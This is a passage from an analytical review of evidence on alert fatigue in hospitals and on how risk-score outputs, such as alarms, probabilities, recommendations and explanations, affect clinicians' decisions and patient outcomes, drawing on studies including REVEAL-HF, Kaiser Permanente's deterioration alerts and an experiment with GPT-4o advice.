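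Whether an override is appropriate is a matter of judgement. Reviewers often accepted an override if the doctor had promised to monitor the patient. Reviewers within each study mostly agreed with one another, but the share of drug interaction alert overrides judged appropriate ranged from 0% to 95% across studies. Differences in the alerts and in the reviewers' criteria could explain that range.

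Even a perfect count of appropriate overrides would not measure fatigue. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* reviewed 382 alerts for drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, and found that only 28 (7.3%) were clinically relevant. A doctor who dismissed all 382 without reading them would miss every relevant alert, yet 93% of those overrides would be correct. A doctor who read every alert and dismissed only the irrelevant ones would miss no relevant alerts, but would have an override rate of 93%, close to the first doctor's 100%.

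### Better measures

A better measure is therefore the share of relevant alerts that clinicians act on. Experts must review patients' records to calculate it, so studies of a million alerts, such as the one by Ancker and colleagues, rarely use it. Ancker and colleagues cite a smaller study in which reviewers looked for drug interaction alerts that had been wrongly overridden. The only factor associated with these errors was the number of less important alerts that arrived at the same time. This is more convincing evidence of fatigue than a high override rate, because it links the number of alerts clinicians receive to the dismissal of alerts that deserved attention.

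Researchers can also measure how clinicians' responses change as they receive more alerts. In the study of kidney alerts, prescribers who had received more than 20 over three years overrode 90.5% of them, while the others overrode 70%. Fatigue may not fully explain this difference, because prescribers who receive many alerts may have different patients, and those who ignore an alert may get it again. Following the same clinicians over time, or varying the number of alerts at random, would be more informative. Ancker and colleagues cite a randomised trial of public health messages in which each additional message per week reduced the odds of remembering a message's content by 41%. This supports the idea that too many messages overload people, though the trial measured memory rather than responses to clinical alerts.

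Interviews can show what clinicians were thinking when they dismissed an alert. For *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors from ten Australian hospital sites. The doctors described three problems: failing to notice an alert, dismissing it after recognising only its title or colour, and spending too much effort working out what it meant. Many did not feel tired by alerts they dismissed at a glance, and some found such alerts useful as a quick prompt. Alerts that took time to understand were the most frustrating, and some doctors eventually began to dismiss them quickly too.

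Clinicians may dismiss an alert quickly out of fatigue, to avoid fatigue, or because they are experts. A slow response can mean careful thought or confusion. Newton and colleagues conclude that hospitals should ask clinicians about fatigue as well as counting overrides and measuring response times. Self-reports are also incomplete, because doctors can't describe alerts they never noticed.

The interviews give some support to each of the three explanations. Doctors reported more fatigue on ward rounds and night shifts, when they were busy, which fits overload. They considered the number of alerts a problem only when the alerts were repetitive or irrelevant or several came at once. After making a mistake, some had stopped habitually clicking through alerts, but the habit returned, which resembles desensitisation. The doctors also copied colleagues who dismissed alerts, which none of the three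 explanations covers. Messages to a whole team also got less attention, and one doctor said, "if it was sent to everyone, it's everyone's job". This could be a problem for systems such as Stanford's, which alert both the nurse and the physician.

### Removing alerts that nobody accepts

Removing alerts that clinicians usually override can lower the override rate even if clinicians respond to the remaining alerts as before. Hospitals often remove such alerts to reduce fatigue, and then treat the lower rate as success. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after it retired irrelevant drug alerts. The same fall can occur without any change in behaviour. If pharmacists override 93 of 100 alerts and the hospital removes 50 of those 93, they will override 43 of the remaining 50, or 86%. Hospitals can tell whether pharmacists pay more attention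 to the remaining alerts only by comparing the same kinds of alert before and after the change.

Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support*, looked for alerts to remove at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. They analysed nearly 3 million alerts from 2019 and 2020, of which staff had accepted 12.3%. They trained a machine-learning model to predict whether staff would accept an alert, based on the patient, user and setting, and turned its patterns into simple rules. One rule was to stop warning about anti-inflammatory drugs in pregnancy when the patient was on the postnatal ward.

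The method produced 1,727 suggestions that passed statistical checks. Of these, 76 fully or partly matched changes the hospital had already made, and clinicians or other staff endorsed another 20 in interviews. Together, these 96 would have removed 278,807 alerts, or 9.3% of the total. More than 90% of the reduction came from two alerts: a prompt to confirm that a patient had arrived in bed, and a warning that a patient's list of home medicines was incomplete. Even if staff had accepted none of the removed alerts, the overall acceptance rate would have risen only from 12.3% to about 13.6%.

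Some of the rejected suggestions show the danger of learning from overrides. Staff in one psychiatric department seldom accepted an alert about patients at risk of suicide, so the method suggested switching it off for them. Clinicians who reviewed the suggestion said the alert was appropriate and the staff might need training. A model that predicts overrides cannot distinguish a useless alert from a useful one that tired staff ignore, so someone has to check each suggestion.

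Liu and colleagues estimated the effect of the 96 changes from old records. They did not measure harm to patients or whether staff would have responded better to the remaining alerts, although Vanderbilt University Medical Center describes the changes as reducing pop-ups while maintaining patient safety.

### From drug alerts to risk scores

Most of this evidence comes from drug alerts, reminders, bedside monitors and laboratory tasks. As far as Newton and colleagues know, none of the doctors they interviewed used AI-based alerts. There is much less evidence about risk scores, and most of it is clinicians' own reports. *Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition* (2022) reports interviews with 15 clinicians at the University of Pennsylvania. One said they had often dismissed sepsis alerts just to clear the screen, and that the alerts displayed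 vital signs but added little for someone who had followed the patient for days. At Michigan, nurses' complaints led the hospital to pause its sepsis alerts.

*Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* cites a survey about 362 alerts from a sepsis warning system. In the survey, 30% of nurses and 9% of doctors and other providers reported that an alert had changed what they did. Fatigue could explain these responses, but so could false alerts or treatment that had already begun. None of these studies tested whether the same clinicians responded less to correct risk alerts after seeing many false ones.

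Whether the older findings apply to risk alerts depends partly on which explanation is right. Desensitisation should matter less for risk alerts because they are much rarer than monitor alarms. The German model of death in intensive care set off about three alarms a day in a ten-bed unit at its lower cut-off, while monitors in a unit that size would produce at least 1,500 a day at the rates above. If overload is the main cause, staff may ignore even an accurate risk alert because they receive so many other messages, and the hospital could help by removing those. If discounting is the main cause, staff would be expected to judge the risk alert by its own record. However, some of the Australian doctors had become suspicious of all alerts after seeing many irrelevant ones.

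Staff also find it harder to learn how accurate a risk alert is. A nurse can often see within seconds that a monitor alarm is false, and a doctor can usually check a drug warning against what the patient already takes. But a prediction about the next 24 hours may come true after the nurse's shift has ended. A correct alert can also look false, as in the Yale comparison, if treatment prevents the event.

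Because risk alerts are rare, luck can also shape a nurse's opinion of them. On the example ward, where 30% of alarms are true, about one nurse in six would get five false alarms before seeing a true one. Those nurses might reasonably conclude that the alarm was useless, unless the hospital told them what happened to the other patients the alarm flagged.

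## How the form of the output changes clinicians' decisions

A risk score's output can be a yes-or-no answer or a probability, it can describe the patient's risk or recommend an action, and it can come with or without an explanation. For a patient at 49% on the example ward, the screen could show the probability, recommend calling a doctor, or list the measurements that raised the score. An alarm that reads "high risk of sepsis" is a yes-or-no description, while one that reads "order antibiotics" is a yes-or-no recommendation. The hospital could add a probability or an explanation to either. These choices are separate, but studies of AI advice often change two of them at once.

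### A single answer or a probability

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, randomly assigned 257 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital to four kinds of AI advice. Each student worked through 15 written cases, which produced 3,855 decisions. Each case had five possible drugs, one of them right. Students divided 100 percentage points among the five drugs, saw the advice, and then divided the points again. The advice came from GPT-4o, a 2024 language model that chose the right drug in 73.4% of the cases in the question bank. The students averaged 61.7% on similar questions without help.

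Half of the students saw one recommended drug, and the rest saw the AI's top two choices with probabilities, such as 70% for one drug and 30% for another. Some students in each half also got a written explanation. The table shows the average probability that students gave to the right drug after seeing the advice. The last column is the average of the other two, weighted by how often the AI was right.

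| Advice | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 89.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Probabilities | 85.7% | 18.2% | 67.7% |
| Single answer with explanation | 95.6% | 7.3% | 72.1% |
| Probabilities with explanation | 91.7% | 11.6% | 70.4% |

Without explanations, students did nearly as well with one format as the other, whether the AI showed a single answer or probabilities. They followed the AI more closely when it gave a single answer, so they gained 3.3 points when it was right and lost 7.8 points when it was wrong. These effects roughly cancel out because the AI was right almost three times as often as it was wrong. If students reacted the same way to any AI, the two formats would do equally well with an AI that was right about 70% of the time. A single answer would work better with a more accurate AI, and probabilities with a less accurate one.

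However, this measure of accuracy rewards certainty. Suppose a student knows only that the AI is right 73% of the time. If the student puts all 100 points on the AI's choice, the right drug gets 73 points on average. If the student gives the honest answer, which is to put 73 points on the AI's choice and split the rest evenly among the other four drugs, the right drug gets only about 55 points on average. Yet the honest answer has the lower average squared error, at 0.45 compared with 0.54, summed over the five drugs.

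The squared error in the experiment can be estimated from two averages that Khanna and colleagues report:

squared error = C − 2A + 1

A is the probability a student assigned to the right drug, and C is the sum of the squares of all five probabilities. C is 1 for a student who is certain and 0.2 for one who spreads the points evenly. Averaged over the groups with and without explanations, showing a single answer instead of probabilities raised A by about 0.01 and C by about 0.05. The squared error was therefore about 0.03 higher with a single answer, where the average error was about 0.50. So students who saw probabilities gave slightly less weight to the right drug, but their estimates were probably a little more accurate overall.

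Students who saw probabilities also came closer to trusting the AI the right amount than those who saw a single answer. Khanna and colleagues calculated how accurate the AI would have to be to justify the change in each student's estimates. When the AI gave no explanations, students who saw a single answer changed their estimates as if it were right about 87% of the time, while those who saw probabilities did so as if it were right about 76% of the time. Its true accuracy was 73%.

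The probability format also named a second drug, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of showing a probability. The second drug may have been right when the AI's first choice was wrong, which alone could explain why students who saw both did better. The probabilities themselves may have been of little use to students. In the 52% of cases where the AI's confidence was above 85%, it was right 74.4% of the time, barely more often than in the other cases. On the example ward, by contrast, probabilities separate patients at 11% from patients at 49%. A near tie with such uninformative probabilities is weak evidence of what well-calibrated ones would do.

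### With and without an explanation

Explanations had a larger effect than probabilities in this experiment. Across both formats, they raised the average probability students gave the right drug from 87.4% to 93.7% when the AI was right, and lowered it from 14.3% to 9.4% when the AI was wrong. GPT-4o writes equally fluent reasons for good and bad choices, so students could not tell which was which from the quality of the explanation.

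Explanations hurt students most when their first choice was right and the AI's was wrong. These students assigned the right drug 35.7% on average after seeing the AI's answer alone, but only 21.3% when it came with an explanation. When the AI was right, students whose first choice was wrong gained 13.9 points from an explanation. Overall, explanations raised the average by 3.3 points. By the same kind of calculation as before, they would do more good than harm if the AI was right more than about 44% of the time.

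Khanna and colleagues also claim that explanations do more harm when the AI shows probabilities. When the AI was wrong, explanations lowered the average by 6.6 points with probabilities but by only 3.1 points with a single answer. The researchers had expected the opposite, because seeing 70% and 30% should remind students that the AI may be wrong. They suggest that a persuasive explanation removes the doubt students would otherwise have when they see a probability.

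The results support a weaker claim. Students who saw probabilities started at 18.2% instead of 10.4%, so their figure had more room to fall. Even after the larger fall, they gave the right drug 11.6%, compared with 7.3% for students who saw an explained single answer. The two falls are fairly similar as a share of the starting figure, at 36% and 30%. In percentage points, they differ by 3.5, which is about the size of the standard error, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

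The same problem affects their conclusion that explained probabilities produce the most dangerous over-reliance (trusting the AI more than its accuracy warrants). When the AI was wrong, students over-relied on it in 76.2% of cases with explained probabilities and 77.0% with explained single answers. Without explanations, the rates were 63.5% for probabilities and 75.8% for single answers. Probabilities alone therefore made students more cautious about wrong advice. Adding explanations removed most of that caution but did not make over-reliance higher with probabilities than with single answers.

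These explanations were paragraphs of medical argument, whereas risk scores more often come with a list of the measurements that raised or lowered the score. In *A qualitative research framework for the design of user-centered displays of explanations*, Barda, Horvat and Hochheiser (2020) showed nurses and doctors in children's intensive care displays of this kind for a model that predicts death in hospital. The staff found them useful for assessing the predictions and preferred displays that took less effort to read. Khanna and colleagues' results are a reason to test such displays on wrong predictions too, because clinicians may find an explanation useful even when it misleads them.

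### Describing a risk or recommending an action

Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) ran the clearest test of wording in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*. They recruited 438 clinicians in the United States and Canada and 516 people without clinical expertise. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or call the police. The instructions were to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether a summary described the man as white or African-American and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim, so participants could read about the same emergency with different descriptions of the man.

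One group had no AI advice. The others saw the output of a language model, which was either unbiased or trained to suggest the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. Some of these participants saw a recommendation, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help", while others saw a flag marking the call for risk of violence. The flag appeared exactly when the other version would have recommended the police, and was absent when it would have recommended medical help, so both versions gave the same yes-or-no information. The experiment therefore compares two ways of wording an alarm and does not test probabilities.

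The table shows how much the odds of calling the police rose when the AI suggested it. An odds ratio of 1 means no effect.

| Participants and model | Recommendation | Flag |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, unbiased model | 2.74 | 1.57 |
| Clinicians, biased model | 2.82 | 0.87 |
| Others, unbiased model | 2.87 | 1.18 |
| Others, biased model | 3.82 | 0.99 |

For a clinician who would otherwise call the police in 30% of cases, an odds ratio of 2.74 means calling them in 54%, and an odds ratio of 1.57 means calling them in 40%. All four effects of recommendations were statistically significant, but the only significant effect of flags was that of the unbiased model on clinicians.

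Participants without AI advice showed no detectable bias. With biased recommendations, clinicians' odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary did not mention. With biased flags, the ratios were 1.12 and 0.79, and neither differed significantly from 1. Adam and colleagues conclude that flags let people keep their original, unbiased judgement. That is a little too strong for clinicians, because the margin of error for African-American men runs from 0.76 to 1.65, so a bias as large as the one from recommendations remains possible. There is much firmer evidence that clinicians followed the biased model less when it only flagged calls.

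A flag has this protective effect because people give it less weight, but they may also give less weight to a good flag. Participants without clinical expertise hardly responded to the unbiased model's flags. Adam and colleagues measured how often people called the police but not whether calling was the right decision, so the experiment cannot show which wording leads to better decisions when the model is sound.

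*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares two forms of decision support with no support. In the experiment, 35 clinicians from surgery, emergency medicine and intensive care watched 12 simulated cases of injured children against a countdown clock and decided whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. In some cases they had no support. In others, a screen collected the findings as a voice reported them and highlighted the abnormal ones. In the rest, the screen also showed a predicted risk and a recommendation at the end. A quarter of the recommendations were deliberately wrong.

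| Comparison | Odds ratio for a correct decision | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Information alone, compared with no support | 1.26 | 0.79 to 1.98 |
| Information and recommendation, compared with no support | 1.80 | 1.21 to 2.70 |
| Information and recommendation, compared with information alone | 1.44 | 0.96 to 2.14 |

Only the combination of information and recommendations was clearly better than no support. But it was not significantly better than information alone, so the experiment does not show that the recommendation made the difference. The predicted risk appeared only alongside the recommendation, and either could have helped. A display with information and a predicted risk but no recommendation would have separated their effects.

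The timing also makes it hard to credit the recommendations with much of the improvement. In 134 of the 408 decisions in cases with recommendations, the clinician had answered and moved on before the recommendation appeared. Clinicians switched from a wrong answer to a right one after seeing a correct recommendation in only 15 decisions. Another 29 correct first answers came after a correct recommendation had appeared, which may have helped. Twelve participants said they had ignored the recommendations altogether.

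The results from the crisis line and the trauma cases are compatible, because recommendations influence people more than flags do. Whether that is good depends on how the system's advice compares with what people would do alone. On trauma cases chosen to be hard, clinicians without support were right about 56% of the time, and the recommendations were right 75% of the time. People answering the crisis calls were unbiased without help, so the biased model could only add bias. Before a hospital words its alarm as an instruction, it should have evidence that the instruction is usually better than its staff's own decision, which is a stricter condition than a good AUROC.

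In a survey of 19 physicians before the trauma experiment, 17 wanted the system to recommend interventions and 15 wanted the probability that the patient would receive one, so most wanted both. One physician asked about a "medium risk" label, "is it recommended, or is it not?" Others worried about the legal consequences of disagreeing with a recorded recommendation. An alarm that only describes a risk leaves staff freer to disagree, but they then have to work out what action to take.

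A display can change a clinician's decision by naming an option, even without recommending it. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) asked 25 doctors training in intensive care to think aloud as they planned treatment for four patients with sepsis. For one patient, who had too much fluid in his body, every AI display mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove fluid, though most did not directly recommend them. Of the 19 doctors who saw one of these displays, 12 considered starting diuretics, and 9 of those 12 did so. Only one of the six doctors without AI considered it. The numbers are small, but listing possible actions beside an alarm seems to act as advice.

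### Better estimates that change few decisions

A probability can improve a clinician's estimate without changing what the clinician does. In *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy* (2025), Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues gave 51 American cancer doctors three written cases of advanced lung cancer. For each case, the doctors estimated how long the patient would live and decided whether to refer the patient to palliative care and whether to discuss wishes for future care. They then saw a prediction from a hypothetical algorithm and answered again. The prediction gave a range of months, compared the patient with the doctor's other patients (for example, by saying that he had a poor prognosis), or did both. Each doctor saw all three versions, one per case, in random order.

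Parikh and colleagues counted an estimate as accurate if it was within a third of a benchmark from a published prognostic index, which they had adjusted for newer treatments.

| What doctors saw | Accurate estimates |
|---|---|
| No prediction | 54.9% |
| Comparison with other patients | 56.8% |
| Range of months | 82.3% |
| Both | 88.2% |

The comparison barely helped. Like an alarm, it puts a patient in a group without showing how high the risk is. But the test favoured the range of months, because doctors had to answer in months and the range was centred on the benchmark, so a doctor who copied its midpoint would always match the benchmark. The gain from the range therefore shows that doctors will adopt a number they are given, but it doesn't show that they would notice a bad one.

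After seeing a prediction, doctors changed only 1.3% of their recommendations about discussing future care and 0.7% of those about palliative care. Guidelines recommend both a discussion and a palliative care referral for all three patients. For the patient with the worst outlook, 98% of doctors had already recommended a discussion and 94% a referral, so few could have added either. Many more could have done so for the patient with the best outlook, for whom only 65% had recommended a discussion and 43% a referral.

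Decisions may have stayed the same because the new estimate fell on the same side of the doctor's threshold as the old one. Doctors may also have wanted to be consistent with the answer they had given a few minutes earlier. Parikh and colleagues suggest that explaining predictions could make them more influential. Khanna and colleagues' experiment supports that, but also shows that explanations make wrong predictions more influential too.

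Nurses may use numbers more readily when the display suits their task. *Inpatient nurses' preferences and decisions with risk information visualization* (2023) tested four ways of showing the risk that a ward patient would deteriorate: a probability, a ratio to a comparison risk, an absolute difference, and a number of people out of 100. Nurses followed three simulated patients and chose an action at each stage. Of the ten who gave a preference, six preferred the probability, two the ratio, two the difference, and none the number out of 100. Nurses also chose more similar actions when they saw the probability. Such agreement is useful on a ward, but it does not show that they chose the right action. All four formats were numbers, so the study does not show whether any of them is better than an alarm.

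In *Technology Acceptance of a Machine Learning Algorithm Predicting Delirium*, hospital staff criticised a display that gave the risk of delirium as a percentage, because they did not know how to interpret it. After a month, the developers replaced it with a bar showing three risk categories and an arrow marking the patient's position. One member of staff said the bar helped to identify patients close to the next category. A category alone would not show how close they were. Staff preferences are weak evidence of a display's usefulness, because people may like a display that does not help them.

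The strongest reason to show intermediate probabilities is that they can prompt doctors to gather more information before committing to a treatment. In the sepsis study, Sivaraman and colleagues found that doctors who saw a moderate risk often did this. For example, when a display rated a patient as likely as not to need vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), one doctor who agreed chose to give a small, rapid dose of fluid and see how the patient responded. Very high or low risks more often made doctors confident in a plan they already had.

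An alarm makes this response harder because it is either on or off. The sepsis study is qualitative, however. Sivaraman and colleagues recorded how doctors reasoned but not whether patients would have done better, and each doctor worked on only four unusually complicated cases. Intensive care doctors are also used to treating a patient in small steps and watching the effect. A ward nurse might work the same way after an ordinary alarm, since the usual first step is to check the patient.

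### How well clinicians estimate probabilities unaided

Hiding the score would matter less if clinicians could estimate probabilities well themselves. Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, surveyed 553 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in American primary care. Participants read four short cases and estimated the probability of disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. A panel of doctors worked out the correct ranges from published research. The table gives the median estimates.

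| Disease | Estimate before the test | Correct range | Estimate after a positive test | Correct range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 80% | 25–42% | 95% | 46–65% |
| Breast cancer | 5% | 0.2–0.3% | 50% | 3–9% |
| Reduced blood flow to the heart | 10% | 1–4.4% | 70% | 2–11% |
| Urinary tract infection | 20% | 0–1% | 80% | 0–8.3% |

Participants also overestimated the risk after negative results. They put the probability of pneumonia after a clear chest X-ray at 50%, when it should have been 10% to 19%, and 73% of them would still have prescribed antibiotics.

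Participants' estimates were wrong mostly because they overestimated the probability of disease before the test. Their estimates therefore stayed too high even when they adjusted them by about the right amount. The likelihood ratio implied by their answers for a urine culture almost exactly matched the evidence. With other tests, they also adjusted badly. A positive exercise test should roughly double or triple the odds of reduced blood flow to the heart, but the typical participant multiplied them by 21. A negative mammogram should greatly reduce the probability of breast cancer, but the typical participant did not lower it at all.

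One question required no clinical knowledge. Participants had to estimate the probability of disease after a positive result, given a prevalence of 1 in 1,000 and a test with 100% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Out of 1,000 people, the test correctly flags the one who has the disease and wrongly flags about 50 others, so the probability is about 2%. The median answer was 95%. Many participants seem to have mistaken the specificity for the probability of disease. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, a survey of 414 doctors in Istanbul, also reports an estimate of 95% on a similar question and overestimation in all six clinical cases.

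A test result that reads only "positive" is much like an alarm, and the same mistake would add a lot of error on the example ward. The alarm's specificity is 90%, but its PPV is only 30%. A nurse who took the alarm to mean a 90% risk would add 0.36 to the squared error for each flagged patient, ten times the error added by hiding the probabilities.

Nurses who answer alarms every day would probably soon stop believing the 90%, because most of the patients they visit would turn out to be fine. The survey participants had only a written case to go on, with no reference material, and more than half were doctors still in training. One participant said that estimating a probability "isn't how you do medicine".

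A clinician who is bad at naming probabilities can still make good decisions. Doctors treating bleeding in the gut knew things about their patients that the standard score missed, although they may never have put a number on the risk. But the survey also suggests that overestimates affect treatment. In it, 71% of participants would have given antibiotics to a man with a positive urine culture who almost certainly had no infection that needed them.

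A model can predict risk more accurately than specialists do for their own patients. *Prospective Comparison of Medical Oncologists and a Machine Learning Model* (Zachariah, Rossi and colleagues, 2022) tested 74 cancer doctors against a model that predicted death within three months. The model was more accurate for the 2,041 patients overall, and for those with breast or digestive cancers. The differences were not statistically significant for lung, genitourinary and rare cancers. A calibrated probability would therefore give many clinicians information that they cannot reliably produce themselves.

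### Whether alarms erode judgement

Alarms may erode clinicians' calibrated judgement of risk because they give too little feedback to learn from. To improve, a clinician has to make an estimate, compare it with a better one or with the outcome, and adjust. A nurse who privately puts a patient's risk at 20% can learn something from a display that reads 49%. An alarm set at 10% shows only that the risk is above that cut-off, which seems to confirm the nurse's estimate. After years of this, staff might stop estimating and wait for the alarm.

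The danger may be greatest for trainees, because those who have only ever worked with alarms may never learn the skill of estimating risk that experienced doctors lose when they stop using it. A surgical trainee in the trauma experiment said that "we quickly start to anchor on the AI unconsciously" and that it would be harder for a junior doctor to go against the system.

The experiments in this section cannot confirm that alarms erode clinicians' judgement, because they measured judgement while people could see the AI's output or minutes after it appeared. None of them followed clinicians through months of work with alarms and then tested their estimates without any. The claim is an inference from how the output works and from short experiments.

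Morgan and colleagues' survey weakens the inference in one respect. Its participants were badly calibrated on primary care problems such as screening for breast cancer, where hospital risk alarms play no part, so similar errors on a ward with alarms would not show that the alarms caused them. Many clinicians may have little calibrated judgement for alarms to erode, and the greater drawback of alarms may be the missed chance to teach clinicians to judge risk.

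Showing probabilities could also harm clinicians' judgement more than alarms do. On the example ward, 865 of every 1,000 patients have no alarm, so nurses still have to judge for themselves how those patients are doing. If a screen shows a probability for all 1,000, nurses can copy a number every time. The doctors in Parikh and colleagues' experiment readily adopted the algorithm's estimates in months, but the experiment does not show that this made them better at estimating for the next patient without the algorithm. Staff who copy the number before forming their own view get no more practice than they would with an alarm. Asking them to record an estimate first would give them that practice, but a busy ward may not have time for it.

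A hospital group could test whether alarms erode clinicians' judgement of risk by randomly assigning some wards to alarms and others to probabilities for a year. Before and after that year, staff would estimate the risk of patients whose scores were hidden, and researchers would compare the estimates with what happened. If estimates became worse on the wards with alarms, that would be evidence of this erosion. If they stayed the same there but improved on the wards with probabilities, staff with alarms would have missed a chance to learn. A third set of wards, with no risk score, would show how much judgement changes through ordinary experience.

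## What alarms did for patients in hospital studies

Studies in working hospitals can measure whether a risk score's output helps patients, while experiments on written cases can measure only how it changes what clinicians think and choose. The hospital trial that came closest to testing the value of a displayed probability found no benefit.

### A probability with no recommended action

The REVEAL-HF trial ran in the Yale New Haven hospitals between November 2019 and March 2021 (Ahmad, Desai and colleagues, 2022, *Alerting Clinicians to 1-Year Mortality Risk in Patients Hospitalized With Heart Failure*). Software identified patients with a raised blood marker of heart strain who had received intravenous diuretics within a day of admission, and randomly assigned 3,124 of them to two groups. When clinicians opened the record of any of the 1,590 patients in the first group, an alert showed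 the patient's estimated risk of dying within a year and a risk category. The alert did not recommend any action. Clinicians saw no estimate for the other 1,534 patients.

In the alert group, 38.9% of patients died within a year or returned to hospital within 30 days, compared with 39.3% in the other group. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the patient counts, runs from about 4 percentage points fewer events with alerts to 3 points more, so a modest benefit or harm remains possible. The groups also received much the same treatment, with no significant differences in discharge prescriptions, implanted defibrillators or referrals to palliative care, so it is hard to see how the estimate could have affected survival.

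One reason may be that the estimate seldom gave doctors grounds to act. According to AJMC's *Heart Failure Prognosis Not Improved by Risk Score Prediction* (2022), the model put 25% of patients at a "very low" risk of death (under 5%) and another 49% at a "low" risk (5% to 15%). An alarm with a cut-off of 15% would not have gone off for these patients. Doctors also seem to have known roughly who was sickest. Palliative care referrals rose with the predicted risk in both groups, including the one where nobody saw the prediction.

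Doctors may also have paid the estimate little attention. It appeared a median of nine times per patient, and clinicians could rate it as appropriate, too high or too low. Most responses (63.6%) were the fourth option, "not sure", according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Provision of 1 year mortality data for patients hospitalized with heart failure*. Ahmad told The Hospitalist that the results cast doubt on whether accurate prognostic information alone leads to better decisions. That is a fair reading, but the hospitals delivered this information as a repeated alert during ordering, and clinicians often dismiss such alerts. A number that doctors could look up when they wanted it might have had a different effect.

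A second trial in the same health system, PROMPT-HF, tested alerts that recommended specific drugs. Researchers randomly assigned 100 clinicians, who treated more than 1,300 patients, to receive the alerts or not (Healio, *EHR alerts boosted prescription of guideline-recommended heart failure therapies*, 2022). In the alert group, 36.2% of patients had a recommended drug added or its dose increased, compared with 26.2% of patients in the other group (I.M. Matters, 2022). A quarter of the clinicians who got alerts accepted the recommendations, and 48% said they would deal with them later.

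The two trials differed in more than the message, so their results do not establish that recommendations work and probabilities do not. PROMPT-HF enrolled only patients whose hearts pumped weakly and who were not already taking all four recommended types of drug, so there was usually something to add. In REVEAL-HF, only 23% of patients had a comparably weak heart, and 82% were already taking a beta-blocker, one of the four types, so even doctors who took the estimate seriously had fewer drugs to offer. The PROMPT-HF figures also cover only prescribing, and do not show that patients lived longer.

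### Kaiser Permanente: an alarm with its own staff

Kaiser Permanente's hospitals in northern California had a separate team answer the alarm. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that calculated each ward patient's risk of dying or needing an unplanned transfer to intensive care within 12 hours. It ran every hour. At its cut-off of 8%, it gave one new alert a day for every 35 patients and caught 49% of deteriorations.

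During a pilot at two hospitals, clinicians could see the scores on dashboards that updated every six hours. When Kaiser extended the system, it hid the scores and alerts from hospital staff to avoid alert fatigue. A specially trained nurse at a remote site received the alert, read the patient's chart and contacted a rapid response nurse in the hospital, who assessed the patient and called the physician. The physician could start a rescue plan, arrange an urgent palliative care consultation, or both. Rapid response nurses were on duty around the clock and had no other patients. The remote nurse then checked that staff had followed the procedure.

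The system went live at 19 more hospitals, one or a few at a time, between August 2016 and January 2019. Escobar and colleagues compared 15,487 hospital stays in which the patient set off an alert with 28,462 in which the patient would have if the system had been running. Within 30 days of reaching the alert threshold, 15.8% of the first group and 20.4% of the second had died. After adjustment for severity of illness, other diseases and the general trend over time, the risk of death was 16% lower with the system (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%). The estimated difference was 3.8 percentage points, or about one death avoided for every 26 stays with an alert. Fewer patients went to intensive care, and stays were shorter.

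An alarm could also harm patients who do not set it off, if it draws nurses away from them. Few studies have checked for this, but Kaiser's did. Among the 504,889 stays without an alert, the risk of death was 3% lower with the system than without it, a difference that could be due to chance. This makes a large harm unlikely, but the reason may be that Kaiser had dedicated staff to handle alerts. A hospital that gave this work to its ward nurses might get a different result.

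Escobar and colleagues found little to explain how the alarm might have reduced deaths. There were no clinically significant differences in how often staff measured vital signs, what treatments patients received or what patients had decided about resuscitation. Fewer patients died without a palliative care referral, but that is an unlikely reason for fewer deaths overall. Apart from the first three, the hospitals did not adopt the system in random order. Unadjusted mortality fell at all 19 hospitals, which could reflect an effective alarm or a general improvement in care. Escobar and colleagues adjusted for the trend over time but accept that a broad change in the hospitals' culture could explain the result.

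### New Jersey: a message to the rapid response team

A 2026 study in *NEJM AI* covers 11 New Jersey hospitals that use the Epic Deterioration Index. This index, also used at Stanford, ranked patients less well than a paper score in the Yale comparison. *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) describes the set-up. The score places patients in a green, yellow or red band. When a patient enters the red band, above 60, the software messages the rapid response team's mobile devices, unless the patient is already receiving intensive or comfort care, or has had a rapid response or sepsis alert in the past six hours.

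The hospitals developed this design in a pilot, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool*. Managers first checked how often alerts went off and whether they concerned the right patients, and adjusted the system because it was too sensitive. They also decided to alert the rapid response team instead of the bedside nurse or the patient's main doctor.

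RWJBarnabas Health (2026), which runs the hospitals, reported results for 23,132 high-risk patients. The share who died in hospital fell from 23.1% before the rollout to 18.6% after it, and the odds of death were 18% lower after adjustment for risk. Rapid response teams saw patients in 37.5% of stays, up from 25.3%, without a significant rise in transfers to intensive care.

The unadjusted death rates amount to a 24% fall in the odds. Adjustment reduced that to 18%, so the later patients were probably somewhat less ill to begin with. The alarm could have contributed to this difference by prompting staff to take vital signs more often. More patients with a brief abnormal reading would then have scored above 60, and the death rate in the high-risk group would have fallen even if nobody's care had improved. Risk adjustment should remove part of this effect, but it can only account for differences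 that the hospitals recorded.

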